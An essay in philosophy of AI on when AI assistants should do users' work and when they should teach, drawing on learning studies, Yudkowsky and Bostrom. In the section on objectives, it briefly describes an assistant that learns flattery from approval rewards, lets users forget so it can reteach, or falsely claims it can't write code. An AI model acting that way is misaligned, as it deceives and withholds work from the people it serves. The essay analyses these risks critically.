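Researchers can ask about situations they could not arrange, such as a safe sea. Their questions can also draw attention to distinctions they would otherwise have missed, such as that between earned and given skill. The Meaning Alignment Institute has tried to build an interview method that separates people's ends from their means. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024) follows the philosopher Charles Taylor in defining values as "criteria, used in choice, which are not merely instrumental". For example, someone choosing a restaurant to catch up with a close friend wants one that is open and where they can talk intimately. Only the second criterion counts as a value, because it concerns something she cherishes.

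A chatbot built on GPT-4 interviewed 500 Americans, representative in age, sex and politics. It asked each of them how ChatGPT should answer one of three difficult questions, such as what a Christian girl who is considering an abortion should do. If a participant replied with a slogan or a rule, the chatbot asked about a time they had lived by it, the good thing it protected, or somebody they admired for following it. It tried to find out what participants paid attention to when they chose. The designers had told it to check that paying attention to these things was part of living well for the participant, and not just a way of getting something else. It then described the value on a short card, which the participant could correct.

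Ninety-seven per cent of participants ended up with a card. Participants also read stories about people who had moved from one value to another, and judged whether those people had become wiser. Afterwards, 89.1 per cent felt the process had represented them well, and 89 per cent thought their value had a fair position among the others.

These are good results for a process that usually took about 15 minutes. They show that people recognised themselves in the cards, but not that the chatbot had correctly separated ends from means. If A's card listed skilful boat handling as one of her values, she might happily approve it because she does value it, though as a means.

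In the one interview that Klingefjord and colleagues print in full, the chatbot doesn't seem to check whether the participant values something for itself. The participant, a Christian woman, began by saying that abortion is murder. When the chatbot asked about her own choices, she recalled a time at college when she thought she was pregnant and would have had an abortion. This question was useful because it led her to describe how her view had changed. Later the chatbot asked whether consulting the Bible made her more confident in her decisions, and she said yes. But that question is about what reading the Bible does for her. To find out whether she values reading it for itself, the chatbot could have asked whether she would still read it if it gave her no confidence. The chatbot also suggested much of the wording that she later accepted.

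One of the stories also blurs the distinction. A parent first wants to instil discipline and later prefers to spark curiosity. In GPT-4's explanation, the parent had wanted discipline in order to encourage achievement and personal growth, and now saw that curiosity could be a more powerful way to foster growth. Both values were supposed to have passed a test showing that they were more than means, yet in the story they are competing means to growth.

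Better questions would help, but people can also be wrong about themselves. The volunteer has never lived beside a safe sea, so her claim that she would keep training there is a prediction. She may also prefer to tell an interviewer that she trains to save lives, because it sounds less self-absorbed than saying she likes being good with boats. And if she has only ever known skill and usefulness together, she may not know which of them she cares about.

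An interviewer could therefore ask the volunteer about both changes in the table, then look for real events that resemble them. A quiet month would not help, because A would still expect to need her skill later. The volunteer's last month before leaving the crew is more informative, because A would have little reason by then to learn anything new about boats. If the volunteer still comes to drills, she may only want to see her friends. If she stays at home working out how the tide runs through a channel she will never have to enter, it is harder to believe that she has A's values, though she may only be doing it out of habit.

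## When an AI assistant should do the task and when it should teach

An AI assistant usually has to respond to a person without knowing which of these values she holds. Suppose a junior programmer asks for working code that looks up customer records and handles missing ones. The assistant can write the code in a few seconds, with or without an explanation, or it can give her a hint and let her write it. She hasn't said whether she wants to be able to do this herself next time, and she may not have thought about it.

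An instrumentalist would decide whether the assistant should teach a user to code by asking what will depend on her skill. If the code is for a friend's hobby website, the assistant should just write it. If a hospital will rely on her to fix the code in an emergency, the assistant should make sure she learns how it works, even if she finds this tedious.

A perfectionist such as Hurka would see some reason to teach her in both cases, because understanding the code develops her ability to reason even if no one needs that understanding. This reason may be weak, since she might develop more by spending the hour on the design of the whole system, so a perfectionist could tell the assistant to write the routine parts. Someone who agrees with Bradford that difficulty adds value might prefer an hour of hints to a five-minute explanation, even if she would understand the code equally well either way.

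On the constitutive view, whether the assistant should do the task or teach it depends on what doing the user's job well involves. When a programmer submits code under her own name, her colleagues will assume she understands it, so understanding it is part of doing honest work. The assistant can write the code but should check that she could explain it to them. A nurse who wants a script to sort the ward's rota isn't claiming to understand programming, so the assistant can just give her one.

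Kant and Johnson would let her choose which abilities to develop. An assistant can't adopt the goal of self-improvement for her, and if she is already working at the cello, she doesn't owe it to herself to master error handling as well.

How much these differences matter in practice depends on whether people learn less when a machine does the work for them.

### What people learn when AI helps

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) is a study of school mathematics. According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, it was a randomised trial with nearly 1,000 students in about fifty classes at a large Turkish high school in autumn 2023. Over four ninety-minute sessions, some students practised with an ordinary chat version of GPT-4, some with a version instructed to give hints instead of solutions, and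 others without AI.

downes.ca's *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, which reproduces the abstract of an early version, gives the main results. The ordinary chatbot improved students' performance in practice by 48 per cent and the hinting version by 127 per cent. When the researchers took the AI away, students who had used the ordinary version did 17 per cent worse than those who had never had it. Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, adds that students who had received hints showed no detectable deficit.

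This favors the hinting version, but it doesn't show that hints taught students more than ordinary practice did. Hints more than doubled performance while students had them, but the only reported benefit afterwards was that they did no detectable harm. Knowledge at Wharton's *Without Guardrails, Generative AI Can Harm Education* reports that students who used AI, including the high achievers, were too optimistic about how much they had learned. An assistant therefore can't find out whether it is teaching people just by asking them.

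Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, studied people much more like the junior programmer. They gave 52 programmers two tasks using Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once, which the participants hadn't used before. One task was to retrieve records and handle the error when a record was missing. Half had a GPT-4o assistant that could write complete, correct code for both tasks. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

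Programmers with the assistant scored 17 per cent lower than those without it and were not significantly faster. The Decoder's *AI coding tools hurt learning unless you ask why, Anthropic study finds* reports that programmers with the assistant took about 23 minutes and scored around 50 per cent on average, compared with about 25 minutes and around 65 per cent for those without it. The time saving was small partly because some people spent more than 30 per cent of the available time writing questions to the assistant.

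Shen and Tamkin also watched everyone's screen recordings and found six patterns in how people used the assistant. Those who handed over the tasks completely took 19.5 minutes and scored 39 per cent. Those who had the assistant generate code and then worked to understand it took 24 minutes and scored 86 per cent. If this difference is real, the junior programmer could have both the code and the understanding in less than five extra minutes. But the groups were tiny, with 26 people divided among six patterns, and people chose their own way of working, so those who asked why the code worked may have been people who would have learned it anyway.

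Other studies that Fan reviews have the same weakness. Contractor and Reyes found that, among 211 people, those who had an assistant later did 0.27 standard deviations better on a test without it, roughly enough to move someone from the middle of a group of 100 past eleven others. People who had asked for explanations gained the most, while those who had asked for finished text lost their gains once the assistant was gone. In trials by Liu and colleagues with 1,222 people, those who had help later did about 0.42 standard deviations worse without it, and the drop was mostly among people who had asked for solutions instead of hints.

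Experiments that assign people to different kinds of help are better evidence about design. Kumar and colleagues ran a trial of empathic communication with 968 people, in which participants practised and the AI only assessed and guided them. The participants improved by nearly a full standard deviation on most measures. This is closer to growth in character than doing better on a mathematics exam, though learning to sound sympathetic isn't quite the same as becoming kind.

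Leaving people to think for themselves can also go wrong. In a semester-long trial with 329 students, Alsaiari and colleagues found that students who received only prompts to reflect on their work often didn't act on them. Students who also received direct advice revised more often. Students can revise without learning, but a beginner who can't use a hint probably won't learn much from it.

Fan concludes that nobody can yet say whether AI is making people in general more or less capable. Companies can see how millions of people use their assistants but not what those people can do without them. The experiments that measure this are small, and too short to measure growth in the sense of lasting improvement. The longest delay Fan mentions is 45 days, after which people who had studied with unrestricted use of a chatbot scored eleven percentage points lower on a surprise test than people who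 had studied traditionally. Most participants in these experiments were learning something new, so the results are evidence that people can fail to gain a skill, not that experts lose one.

An instrumentalist may also ask why researchers test the programmer without the assistant. If she will always have one, her score without it seems no more important than an accountant's ability to do long division. On this view, her unaided skill matters only if the assistant might fail.

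### Skill as insurance

The earlier model of training can show how likely and how serious a failure has to be. Suppose the lifeboat station buys a machine that does everything a fully competent volunteer could do but fails one time in ten. The chance of a rescue is still 0.2, so the chance that anybody will need the volunteer's skill is only 0.02. Her first hour of practice costs 1 unit and raises her competence by about 0.01, so practice pays only if:

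0.2 × 0.1 × loss × 0.01 > 1

This means that the loss at stake must be more than 5,000 for practice to be worthwhile, compared with 500 without the machine. At the original stakes of 1,000, the volunteer should have practised for 69 hours before the machine arrived, but should stop once it does. The next table uses a loss of 10,000 instead.

| How often the machine fails | Loss above which practice pays | Best hours | Competence | Remaining loss plus cost of practice |
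|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always (no machine) | 500 | 300 | 0.95 | 400 |
| 1 time in 10 | 5,000 | 69 | 0.5 | 169 |
| 1 time in 100 | 50,000 | 0 | 0 | 20 |

A more reliable machine makes people less skilled but better off, as the falling values in the last column show. The remaining failures are worse, however, because a half-competent volunteer can limit the loss to 5,000 when a machine that fails one time in ten breaks down during a rescue, but nobody can help when the machine fails only one time in a hundred, and the whole 10,000 is lost. An instrumentalist who looks only at averages will accept this, though one who especially fears catastrophes may want more practice than the amount in the table.

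Learning skills that fade is harder to justify. Suppose the chance of a rescue is 0.02 in each of ten years and the volunteer has to relearn everything each year. Even if the machine fails one time in ten, her practice in any one year has only a 0.002 chance of being needed, so it is worthwhile only if the loss is more than 50,000.

Keeping up a skill is easier to justify when one person can cover several places. A volunteer who could take over at any of ten stations is about ten times as likely to be useful, so for her the threshold falls from 5,000 back to 500. The insurance argument is therefore a stronger reason for somebody to keep up a skill than for everybody to. A company may need a few programmers who can manage without an assistant, but the junior programmer need not be one of them. Sharing a volunteer doesn't work if the same fault stops all the machines on the same night, because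 she can't be at ten stations at once.

The model also depends on people knowing when the machine has failed. A volunteer can see that the rescue machine has stopped, but faulty code may lose records for months before anyone notices. Shen and Tamkin designed their quiz with this problem in mind. They tested whether people could find errors, read code and understand the main concepts, and left out writing code, which they thought mattered less for supervising AI. The programmer also has to check every piece of code she receives, not just the faulty ones, so this insurance takes more work than the table suggests. If she is learning in order to supervise the assistant, it should teach her to recognise bad code before it teaches her to write code herself.

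None of this would affect someone who values competence only for its own sake, because she would practise just as much if the machine never failed.

### What to tell the machine to pursue

An engineer who wants an assistant to respect one of these views has to turn it into an objective. The simplest objective is to satisfy people's requests, which suits the nurse with the rota and leaves the programmer free to ask for a lesson.

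However, people may ask for something that doesn't serve their own aims. Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026) note in *Positive Alignment* that users might prefer a quick answer to real understanding, or flattery to the truth. If engineers train an assistant on users' immediate approval, it will learn to give quick answers and flattery. The programmer is also unlikely to complain about missing skills if, like the overconfident students, she doesn't notice that she lacks them.

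A second possibility is to add a term for learning, so that the assistant scores points both for finished work and for what the person learns. Here are some invented scores for the programmer's request, where *w* is the weight the engineer gives to learning.

| What the assistant does | Finished work | Learning | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes the code | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Writes and explains it | 8 | 4 | 8 + 4*w* |
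| Gives only hints | 5 | 8 | 5 + 8*w* |

If *w* is below 0.5, the assistant should just write the code. Between 0.5 and 0.75 it should also explain the code, and above 0.75 it should give only hints. People who disagree about the value of growth will therefore disagree about *w*. An instrumentalist thinks *w* depends on how likely the programmer is to need the skill, and so should fall towards zero as assistants become more reliable, while someone who thinks skill is good in itself would keep *w* above zero however reliable assistants become.

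It isn't obvious how to reward learning either. If the assistant earns points whenever the programmer learns something and loses none when she forgets it, it has a reason to let her forget so that it can teach her again. If the engineer uses potential-based shaping to take points back, the rewards for learning cancel out over time, and the assistant behaves as it would without them. It is safer to reward the assistant for her level of skill at each stage. But that requires a measure of skill, and using quiz scores would reward the assistant for teaching her only what the quiz tests.

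Such an assistant might also learn to lie. Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, describe a "paternalism loophole" in systems that pursue good outcomes for people. Overconfidence can make people persist, so a system designed to get someone to train for a marathon may exaggerate her chances. Similarly, an assistant rewarded for how much the programmer learns might falsely tell her that it can't write the code. Kazeev and Phan propose making honesty a limit on what the system may do, instead of one more item to weigh against the benefits. This seems right, and the assistant could still tell her that it thinks she should try first.

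A third possibility is to maximise *empowerment*, which is roughly how much control a person has over what happens next. Researchers often measure it by the mutual information between a person's actions and the outcomes, meaning how much we could learn about one from the other (Kanwal and Tran, 2026, *Constructive Alignment*). If the programmer can reliably produce any of eight different programs, she has log₂ 8 = 3 bits of empowerment, compared with 1 bit if she can produce only two.

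Empowerment doesn't distinguish being able to write a program from being able to ask for one. If an assistant always obeys, a user choosing among eight programs has 3 bits of empowerment whether or not she can code. If the assistant fails one time in ten, and she can write only two of the eight programs without it, her average is 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 1 = 2.8 bits. Teaching her to write all eight would add just 0.2 bits. Skill therefore counts mainly as insurance against the assistant failing, although many people would expect independence to count for its own sake.

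Empowerment also counts options regardless of whether they are worth having, and people often have to give up options to grow. A woman who spends twelve years becoming a surgeon will probably never be a concert pianist. An assistant that aimed to keep all her options open might prefer that she remain a promising beginner at both.

Kanwal and Tran avoid some of this by giving empowerment a limited role. They want an AI system to rely on empowerment more when it is less sure what a person wants, and they say empowerment must account for her beliefs and preferences as well as her circumstances. This is sensible with a beginner. If nobody knows yet whether the programmer will come to love her trade, an assistant shouldn't make it hard for her to find out. But Kanwal and Tran give no formula for this limit on AI systems, as they do for their other four, so engineers would still have to decide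 what counts as a valuable option.

The fourth possibility is *reflective endorsement*. Kanwal and Tran distinguish several layers of preference, from momentary wants to lasting values. The programmer might want to go home on time, keep her job and become someone her colleagues can rely on. Her request may express only the first of these. Kanwal and Tran propose that an assistant should be allowed to act only if the person's regret would not exceed a set limit when she judges the whole course of events by the preferences she has at the end.

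The assistant helps form the person who later judges how it treated her. A programmer who receives finished code for ten years may lose interest in how programs work and be glad that she never wasted time on it. If the assistant had given her hints instead, she might have come to love programming and be horrified at the thought of having missed it. She would endorse the assistant's approach in either case, so the assistant can't use her endorsement to decide which person to help her become.

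Kanwal and Tran add a limit on how far and how fast a system may change somebody's preferences, compared with what would have happened otherwise. They suggest that in education the comparison might be with a human tutor. But a tutor would have encouraged the programmer to care about understanding, while a colleague who did the work for her would not. The engineer who chooses the comparison is therefore already taking a position on whether the programmer ought to grow. Kanwal and Tran accept that such value judgements are unavoidable and want people to make them openly.

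### Assistants that help people develop

Laukkonen and colleagues argue that AI systems should do more than avoid harm, just as doctors promote health as well as treat disease, and clients hire lawyers for their judgement as well as to carry out instructions. They want researchers to follow people over time to find out whether an assistant helps them grow or makes them dependent. Some of the group work at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, but they write in their own names.

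They call one possible measure scaffolded success, meaning that the assistant helps a person finish a task while also building the skills she needs to do it alone later, or at least to supervise it expertly. By this measure, the best pattern in Shen and Tamkin's study would be a success and complete delegation a failure, even though both produced working code.

They don't choose between the main theories of well-being. They suggest that developing virtues helps people achieve meaningful goals, which brings satisfaction and happiness. A perfectionist would welcome this conclusion but might notice that it treats virtue as the first step towards something else. The theories also have different implications when these goods conflict, as when the programmer must choose between learning something tonight and seeing her children before bedtime.

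Developers already publish descriptions of how their assistants should behave. According to Laukkonen and colleagues, a December 2025 update to OpenAI's Model Spec includes the directives "love humanity, be curious, be warm". They say that Anthropic's constitution for its assistant Claude, an eighty-page document from January 2026, favours ethical reasoning over lists of forbidden actions and gives weight to genuine helpfulness. They think both documents already describe a good character for the assistant, and that future versions should address which capacities it should cultivate in its *users*. A curious assistant won't necessarily make its users curious, since they may have little reason to wonder about questions it answers immediately.

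The obvious objection to teaching the programmer is that it is paternalistic. She is an adult who asked for code, and an assistant that gives her a lesson instead has put its own idea of her good in place of hers. Laukkonen and colleagues ask when a system may resist what someone wants for the sake of her long-term flourishing, and who is entitled to decide what flourishing is.

Their answer is that the person should decide. One person may choose an assistant that simply follows instructions, while another may authorise hers to hold her to her longer-term goals. They call the second arrangement consented guidance, as opposed to a company imposing those goals on her. They also think no central authority could define a good life for everyone without becoming paternalistic or authoritarian, so they would like people to be able to choose among values packages from many organisations. For example,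 a parent might buy one for homeschooling from an educational charity.

If a programmer has thought about what she wants and switched on a learning mode in January, a hint in March is what she asked for. But she may say in March that she is tired and just wants the code. This raises the puzzle about duties to oneself again, because the person who made the demand is also the person who wants to be released from it. An assistant could remind her of her earlier choice and then write the code. Refusing would make sense only if she had asked it in advance to refuse, as people sometimes ask a friend to keep their cigarettes from them.

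The answer is less helpful for someone who has never chosen, because the assistant still has to do something by default. Kanwal and Tran argue that systems which structure people's interactions are never neutral, since every design makes some things easier to learn and to want. This weakens the charge that teaching by default is paternalistic, but doesn't remove it. Handing over the code may influence the programmer as much as withholding it, but only withholding it goes against what she asked for. The best default seems to be giving her the code with a short explanation she can skip, since this takes little extra effort and leaves the decision with her.

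Consent also works badly for the kind of learning that Callard describes, in which people can't yet see what is good about what they are learning to value. The programmer can't give fully informed consent to becoming someone who loves elegant code. She can still sign up for a course on the advice of people who do love it, and drop the course if they turn out to be wrong. An assistant could make a similar offer, provided that she could stop just as easily.

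### Acting on the wishes of people we might become

Kanwal and Tran rely on the preferences a person actually ends up with. A more ambitious approach is to predict what she would want if she had developed further. Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) proposed this for a superintelligent AI that would act on behalf of all humanity.

Yudkowsky begins with Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, although the diamond is in box B. He says that Fred's decision is for box A but his *volition* is for box B, because Fred would choose it if he knew the facts. Yudkowsky lists several ways to help Fred, including advising him to choose again, secretly moving the diamond into box A, and letting him make the mistake so that he learns to choose boxes more carefully. An assistant that quietly writes correct code for the programmer is like a helper who secretly moves the diamond.

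Working out what people want from an AI is hard. Yudkowsky proposes that the AI predict what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were and "had grown up farther together". It would act where their predicted wishes agreed. The word "together" matters because people develop by dealing with one another, so he doesn't want the AI to predict what each person would become alone.

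Yudkowsky includes growth because he thinks people's moral beliefs have improved and probably still have a long way to go. Racial segregation on buses horrifies people now, though it was normal within living memory. Our descendants may feel the same horror about something we consider harmless, and he would like the AI to discover this in advance. His possible examples include keeping chimpanzees in cages and sending children to school.

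Such predictions can go wrong, so he describes three warning signs. *Spread* means that a person's future wishes are unpredictable, *muddle* that they contradict each other, and *distance* that they would be hard to explain to her as she is now. Yudkowsky thinks distant wishes should have more power to prevent things than to require them. If our remote descendants would value cheesecake enormously for reasons we can't understand, that is a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake but a good reason to stop anyone from destroying it. By the same rule, if they would treasure seamanship, the AI might stop the last lifeboat from being scrapped, but it shouldn't make everyone do drills.

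He doesn't think ordinary helpers should go nearly so far. People predict each other badly and are too fond of interfering for somebody's own good, so a person who has heard the argument and still disagrees should make the final decision. He would apply different rules to a superintelligence. Today's assistants seem more like ordinary helpers in this respect, since they have limited knowledge of the person they are talking to. An assistant could tell the programmer that she will probably want to understand the error handling, but if she still says no, it should give her the code.

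In Yudkowsky's proposal, the AI finds out what people value by predicting how they would grow, then acts on the wishes they would have. Nobody actually needs to grow. An assistant could treat the programmer the same way by predicting the code she would write after ten years' experience and giving it to her now, but she would still have only a beginner's understanding of it.

An instrumentalist should welcome this arrangement, as she would the pill. If wise decisions matter only for their results, predicting what wiser people would decide is as good as making people wiser, and it's faster. Her one worry is that people who haven't grown may not be able to tell when the prediction is wrong. Yudkowsky wants the AI to stop or ask a programmer when people's wishes are too chaotic to predict, but that only helps if the AI detects its own mistakes.

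A perfectionist would object that predicting that people would become wiser doesn't make anyone wiser. Yudkowsky might answer that if people who had grown up farther would want the rest of us to do our own growing, the AI should let us. He lists self-reliance among the things he values in humanity, and he hopes to see "ourselves creating and becoming the minds who rethink" the most important decisions. He also describes the proposal as a way of asking what solution people want, not as the solution itself. If people chose to live under such a system, he would prefer it to set a few background rules that they could understand and use, instead of managing every detail of their lives.

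It is still unclear how much weight the AI should give to the views of those predicted people. They are predicted to have grown, and people who have spent ten years on something tend to think it was worthwhile. They may approve of growth for the same reason that the programmer who received hints approves of hints.

On the constitutive view, seeing for oneself that something is wrong is part of acting well. If people gave up a cruel practice because an AI predicted they would come to be ashamed of it, they would behave better without understanding why it was cruel. But the victims suffer while people are learning this. Under Hurka's comparative principle, it can't be better for a cruelty to continue so that people can outgrow it by themselves. An AI that could predict their shame would therefore have good reason to warn them at once, and they could afterwards come to understand why the practice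 was cruel. The case for letting people find their own way is much stronger when nobody else will suffer from their mistakes.

The same reasoning applies to the programmer. If patients will be at risk tonight unless the hospital's code works, the assistant should write the code now. In the morning, it can offer to teach her how the code works.

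## What remains of growth when machines can meet every need

The hospital's programmer has a practical reason to learn as long as her assistant might fail or mislead her. In *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom (2024) considers a future where that reason is gone. He supposes people have built superintelligent AI safely and used it well, so that nobody needs human effort for any practical purpose. He calls this the *post-instrumental condition*. In this future, people can also alter their own abilities and desires as well as their surroundings.

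Losing one's job to a machine is only a small part of this. Bostrom calls it *shallow redundancy*, according to *Deep Utopia* (Hammerton, 2024), a review of his book of the same name. Bostrom thinks people without jobs could live well in a culture that taught them to enjoy sport, nature, conversation and the arts. Under *deep redundancy*, machines would also be better at the things people do to improve themselves. Tiny robots could keep someone fit during sleep, and a machine could edit a person's brain to add knowledge and skills they had never studied. In *The path to utopia* (2024), a Clearer Thinking podcast interview, Bostrom says that educating oneself, getting fit and redecorating the house are the sort of projects that now make up much of people's lives. The results of all of them would be available on demand.

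The sea would therefore be safe, and the volunteer's pill would exist. Of the three volunteers who each trained for 69 hours, A, who cared only about averting losses, would have no further use for seamanship. B, who valued competence for itself, would have the machine install it and stop going to drills. Only C, who wanted to earn competence, would keep attending. So even if skill has terminal value, people will keep learning in the slow, ordinary way only if they also value how they acquire it.

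Brain editing may arrive long after machines have taken over most work. In *Transcript for Interview with Nick Bostrom* (Bi, 2025), Bostrom describes what downloading a skill would require. A machine would have to read how the person's synapses, possibly trillions of them, are arranged and work out what they encode. It would then have to calculate which changes would add the skill without damaging what was already there or altering her personality too much, and make those changes. Bostrom thinks this is a task for mature superintelligence, and that until then the best methods are the traditional ones, such as reading, thinking, talking and meditating. Bi finds this encouraging, because even if a machine may soon produce a better interview about Bostrom's work than Bi can, Bi will still have to read that work to understand it.

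### The reasons Bostrom thinks survive

Bostrom begins with pleasure, which he thinks people dismiss too quickly, and adds the contemplation of beauty, truth and goodness. These give people a reason to have refined capacities. Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* gives the example of someone whose brain a machine has altered to read as perceptively as the critic Harold Bloom. She could spend centuries with the great books, but she would not need to have developed her skill by reading.

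Bostrom next adds what he calls artificial purpose. A golfer wants to get a ball into eighteen holes using a golf club, though it would be easier to carry the ball round and drop it in. People in utopia could likewise adopt goals that rule out technological shortcuts. Someone could decide to learn the oboe without brain editing, just as people now decide to climb a mountain without a helicopter. This is the first of his reasons that supports gaining a capacity as well as having one.

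Some people will feel that such purposes are fake, so Bostrom looks for others that a person doesn't simply make up for herself, and finds them in what other people want. If a man cares about his friend's wishes and she wants him to do something himself, he can't satisfy her by sending a machine. Spencer Greenberg, who interviewed Bostrom, suggests the example of a wedding speech. A couple who ask an old friend to speak may be disappointed to learn that an AI wrote every word, even if the speech was excellent. Traditions can work the same way, since a family doesn't keep one up by building robots to perform it. The Independent mentions another example from the book, a gift made by hand to express the giver's feelings for the recipient.

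Bostrom also expects people to notice what he calls quiet values. We may overlook reasons such as honouring our ancestors or giving our lives a beautiful shape because there is so much pain and injustice to attend to, just as we can't see the stars by day because the sun is so bright. He thinks it would be right to give these quieter reasons more weight if those evils went away. This contradicts the instrumentalist's conclusion that there is nothing to train for once nothing is urgent, though it is consistent with her model of training, in which the hours went to whatever was most urgent.

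Growth in character has a separate defence. According to Hammerton, Bostrom discusses the philosopher Thaddeus Metz's theory that a life is meaningful partly because it produces something of value. People whose efforts are redundant can't meet this condition. Bostrom asks why it wouldn't be enough to be a virtuous person who loves and appreciates the good things around her. Deep utopia would give her better opportunities to do this. Hurka's account of virtue as a fitting attitude supports Bostrom here, because a person can have a fitting attitude to her neighbour's happiness without having caused it. But the account also allows a machine to install that attitude, so while it gives her a reason to be kind, it doesn't give her a reason to become kind through her own effort.

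People who value improving, as Dewey did, may also worry about running out of room to improve. Bostrom thinks adults progress more slowly than babies, relative to what they already know, though the higher level they have reached may compensate. He jokes that his lectures can't do as much for his students as a toy xylophone did when they were one year old. Even if people could develop no further, he thinks their lives could still resemble a kaleidoscope, which keeps forming new patterns within fixed limits. That should satisfy someone who values the level a person reaches, but not someone who values improvement. For people who value improvement, Bostrom suggests in Bi's interview that ignorance might become scarce, so those with very long lives could save some mysteries and solve one now and then, as they might save bottles of champagne from a good year.

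### What his reviewers doubt

Scott Alexander, who wrote the Astral Codex Ten review, finds some of the purposes that depend on other people gimmicky. In his example, one person pledges to be sad unless another climbs Everest, so that the climber will have somebody to save. Such a pledge could still do more good than harm on average. If the sadness counts as −20, the climber has a 30 per cent chance of failing, and having a purpose is worth 10 to him, the pledge has an expected value of 10 − 6 = 4. The person at risk has also agreed to it, unlike the crew of a sinking trawler. But she has made up a problem so that he can solve it, and he may find it hard to forget this while climbing. The couple who want a speech are different, because they wanted their friend to speak for their own reasons and not to give him a purpose.

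Hammerton's main complaint is that Bostrom never says how to weigh one kind of good against another. We can't tell whether pleasure and beauty would make up for a loss of meaning without some account of how much each counts. Bostrom also doesn't systematically defend his own theory of meaning against its rivals. This is a fair criticism of a book of more than 500 pages, though there is no generally accepted way of weighing these goods.

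In Arena Magazine's *The Prophet of Doom Gets Positive*, Ginevra Davis highlights the book's less comforting point that many activities people think they value for their own sake owe much of their appeal to being useful, and lose it once a person's help is no longer needed. Her main example is raising children. If an AI nanny would be better for the child in every way, a parent who insists on doing the job herself is doing the child some harm. This suggests that many people resemble the owner of the frying pan, who would stop treasuring it if she had no use for it. Bostrom gives a partial answer in Bi's interview. Even if a robot could replace a parent without anyone noticing, the child would lose a relationship with a particular person that may have been worth continuing.

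Other critics doubt that we can predict what people will value. In *Bostrom's Deep Utopia*, on Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson thinks Bostrom asks what would satisfy academics in rich Western countries today and says little about honour, conquest or having a great many descendants. In *Deep Utopia* (2024), Bayesian Investor also considers the important objections to be those against Bostrom's intuitions about what people will want. These objections matter for forecasting, but a change in what people want wouldn't settle whether growth is good in itself.

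### Lederman on the end of service

In *ChatGPT and the Meaning of Life*, the philosopher Harvey Lederman describes fits of dread at the thought that machines will do everyone's work. The essay appeared in 2025 as a guest post on the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's blog, and the University of Texas reprinted the first part in April 2026. Lederman asks whether his dread responds to a real loss.

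Lederman grew up thinking that making a discovery was one of the best things a person could do, and if machines discover everything first, people will no longer be able to do it. He now thinks being first has no value in itself. If we learned that an alien had discovered penicillin thousands of years before Alexander Fleming, we wouldn't think any less of Fleming's life, because he still relieved so much human suffering. But Lederman thinks that understanding some truths, for example about mathematics or the nature of our existence, may well be good in itself, even if a machine understood them first. That would leave people with a reason to study, but it doesn't console him much, because he was trained to produce knowledge.

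Lederman is more troubled by the loss of *service*, meaning work that meets other people's significant needs or wants. He thinks service is good in itself and makes the life of the person who does it go better. The lifeboat crew's rescues are a clear case. Such work would not exist in a post-instrumental world, so he accepts that something of value would disappear. But he denies that people would be worse off on balance, because love, friendship and new works of art could more than make up for the loss. He also thinks pessimists forget how bad most work is. He mentions Luo Huazhang, a former factory worker in Sichuan who gave up looking for a tolerable job, cycled to Tibet and wrote a popular post in praise of "lying flat".

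Lederman is hardest on people who would regret the change more than this. He thinks it would be a strange narcissism to complain that the end of other people's suffering and disease "deprives you of the chance to be a hero". Hurka's comparative principle, that a good response to an evil is worth less than the evil is bad, supports the same conclusion.

Lederman still thinks people could reasonably grieve the loss of needed work. His wife's family comes from a valley in the Italian Alps where the local dialects are dying out, along with their many words for the stages of preparing a chestnut. The old people miss that way of life, but they don't want to return to it, because fifty years ago they couldn't be sure of a meal. He expects to feel much the same about needed work.

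### What a pessimist can answer

Lederman's charge of narcissism, like Williams's charge of self-indulgence, is about a motive. A pessimist can agree that it would be narcissistic to want diseases back in order to be a hero, but deny that she wants this. She may be thinking of her grandchildren, who will never experience being useful to anybody, and she may be entirely willing to give up her own chances of heroism for their sake.

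She can also distinguish need from suffering, which Lederman's remark conflates. A child who can't yet read needs a teacher, and a family sitting down to supper needs bread, but none of them is suffering. So she can welcome the end of cancer and still regret that nobody needs a baker.

As Lederman explains, Karl Marx's notebooks of 1844 describe how people come to recognise one another by producing what others need, and so become fully conscious of themselves and realise their human nature. If Marx is right, the end of needed work would remove the instrumental reason for growth and also prevent growth that perfectionists value for itself, because a person could practise the oboe all day and never develop the part of her nature that depends on being needed.

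Lederman calls such laments "misplaced machismo" and says we shouldn't mistake the way two philosophers grew up for the fundamental values of human life. That is a reason to be less confident in Marx's view. But Lederman's own liking for art and long journeys presumably comes partly from his upbringing too, so this argument doesn't favour either side by itself. His evidence about work is also weaker than it looks. Luo hated working in a factory, but that doesn't show he would have hated being needed, since many people who hate their jobs are glad that their children depend on them.

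A better reply is that people don't have to be indispensable to do things for each other. Someone who bakes her brother a birthday cake knows that he could have bought a better one, but he values hers because she made it. Lederman suggests something similar about caring for children. Much of it meets small needs, and he thinks the value of helping one another might outweigh a robot's greater skill. But this kind of affection is mostly found between people who already know each other. A baker sells most of her bread to people she hardly knows, who would have no particular reason to prefer her loaf to a machine's. So the pessimist seems right that people would largely stop being useful to strangers, and that this is worth regretting even for someone with no wish to be a hero.

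She would find it much harder to show that the loss outweighs the gains. She would have to prefer a world with both needed work and the diseases to a world with neither. If Marx's account of human nature required that preference, most people would sooner doubt the account, as Dorsey predicts. Her argument is stronger as advice about what to ask of a machine. If people can have needs without suffering, a powerful machine could end the suffering and leave them some of the needs.

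### Which problems to leave for people

Yudkowsky (2009), in *Higher Purpose*, proposes a rule for doing roughly this. He says the purpose of a benevolent superintelligence would be to fix every problem whose immediate repair matters more than our repairing it by our own efforts. (He adds that this may not be the actual test by which it would decide.)

Yudkowsky arrives at the rule because he is suspicious of people who adopt good causes to give their lives a purpose. He compares this to choosing curtains to brighten a living room, and thinks it treats other people as a stream of victims for one's own benefit. In his view, a person with a real purpose notices something terrible, such as the hundred thousand people who die of old age every day, and tries to do something about it. He would rather step in front of a train than ask for more victims to keep himself busy. Yet he counts altruism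 among the things he values in humanity, and he asks whether saving everyone would make the wish to save people obsolete.

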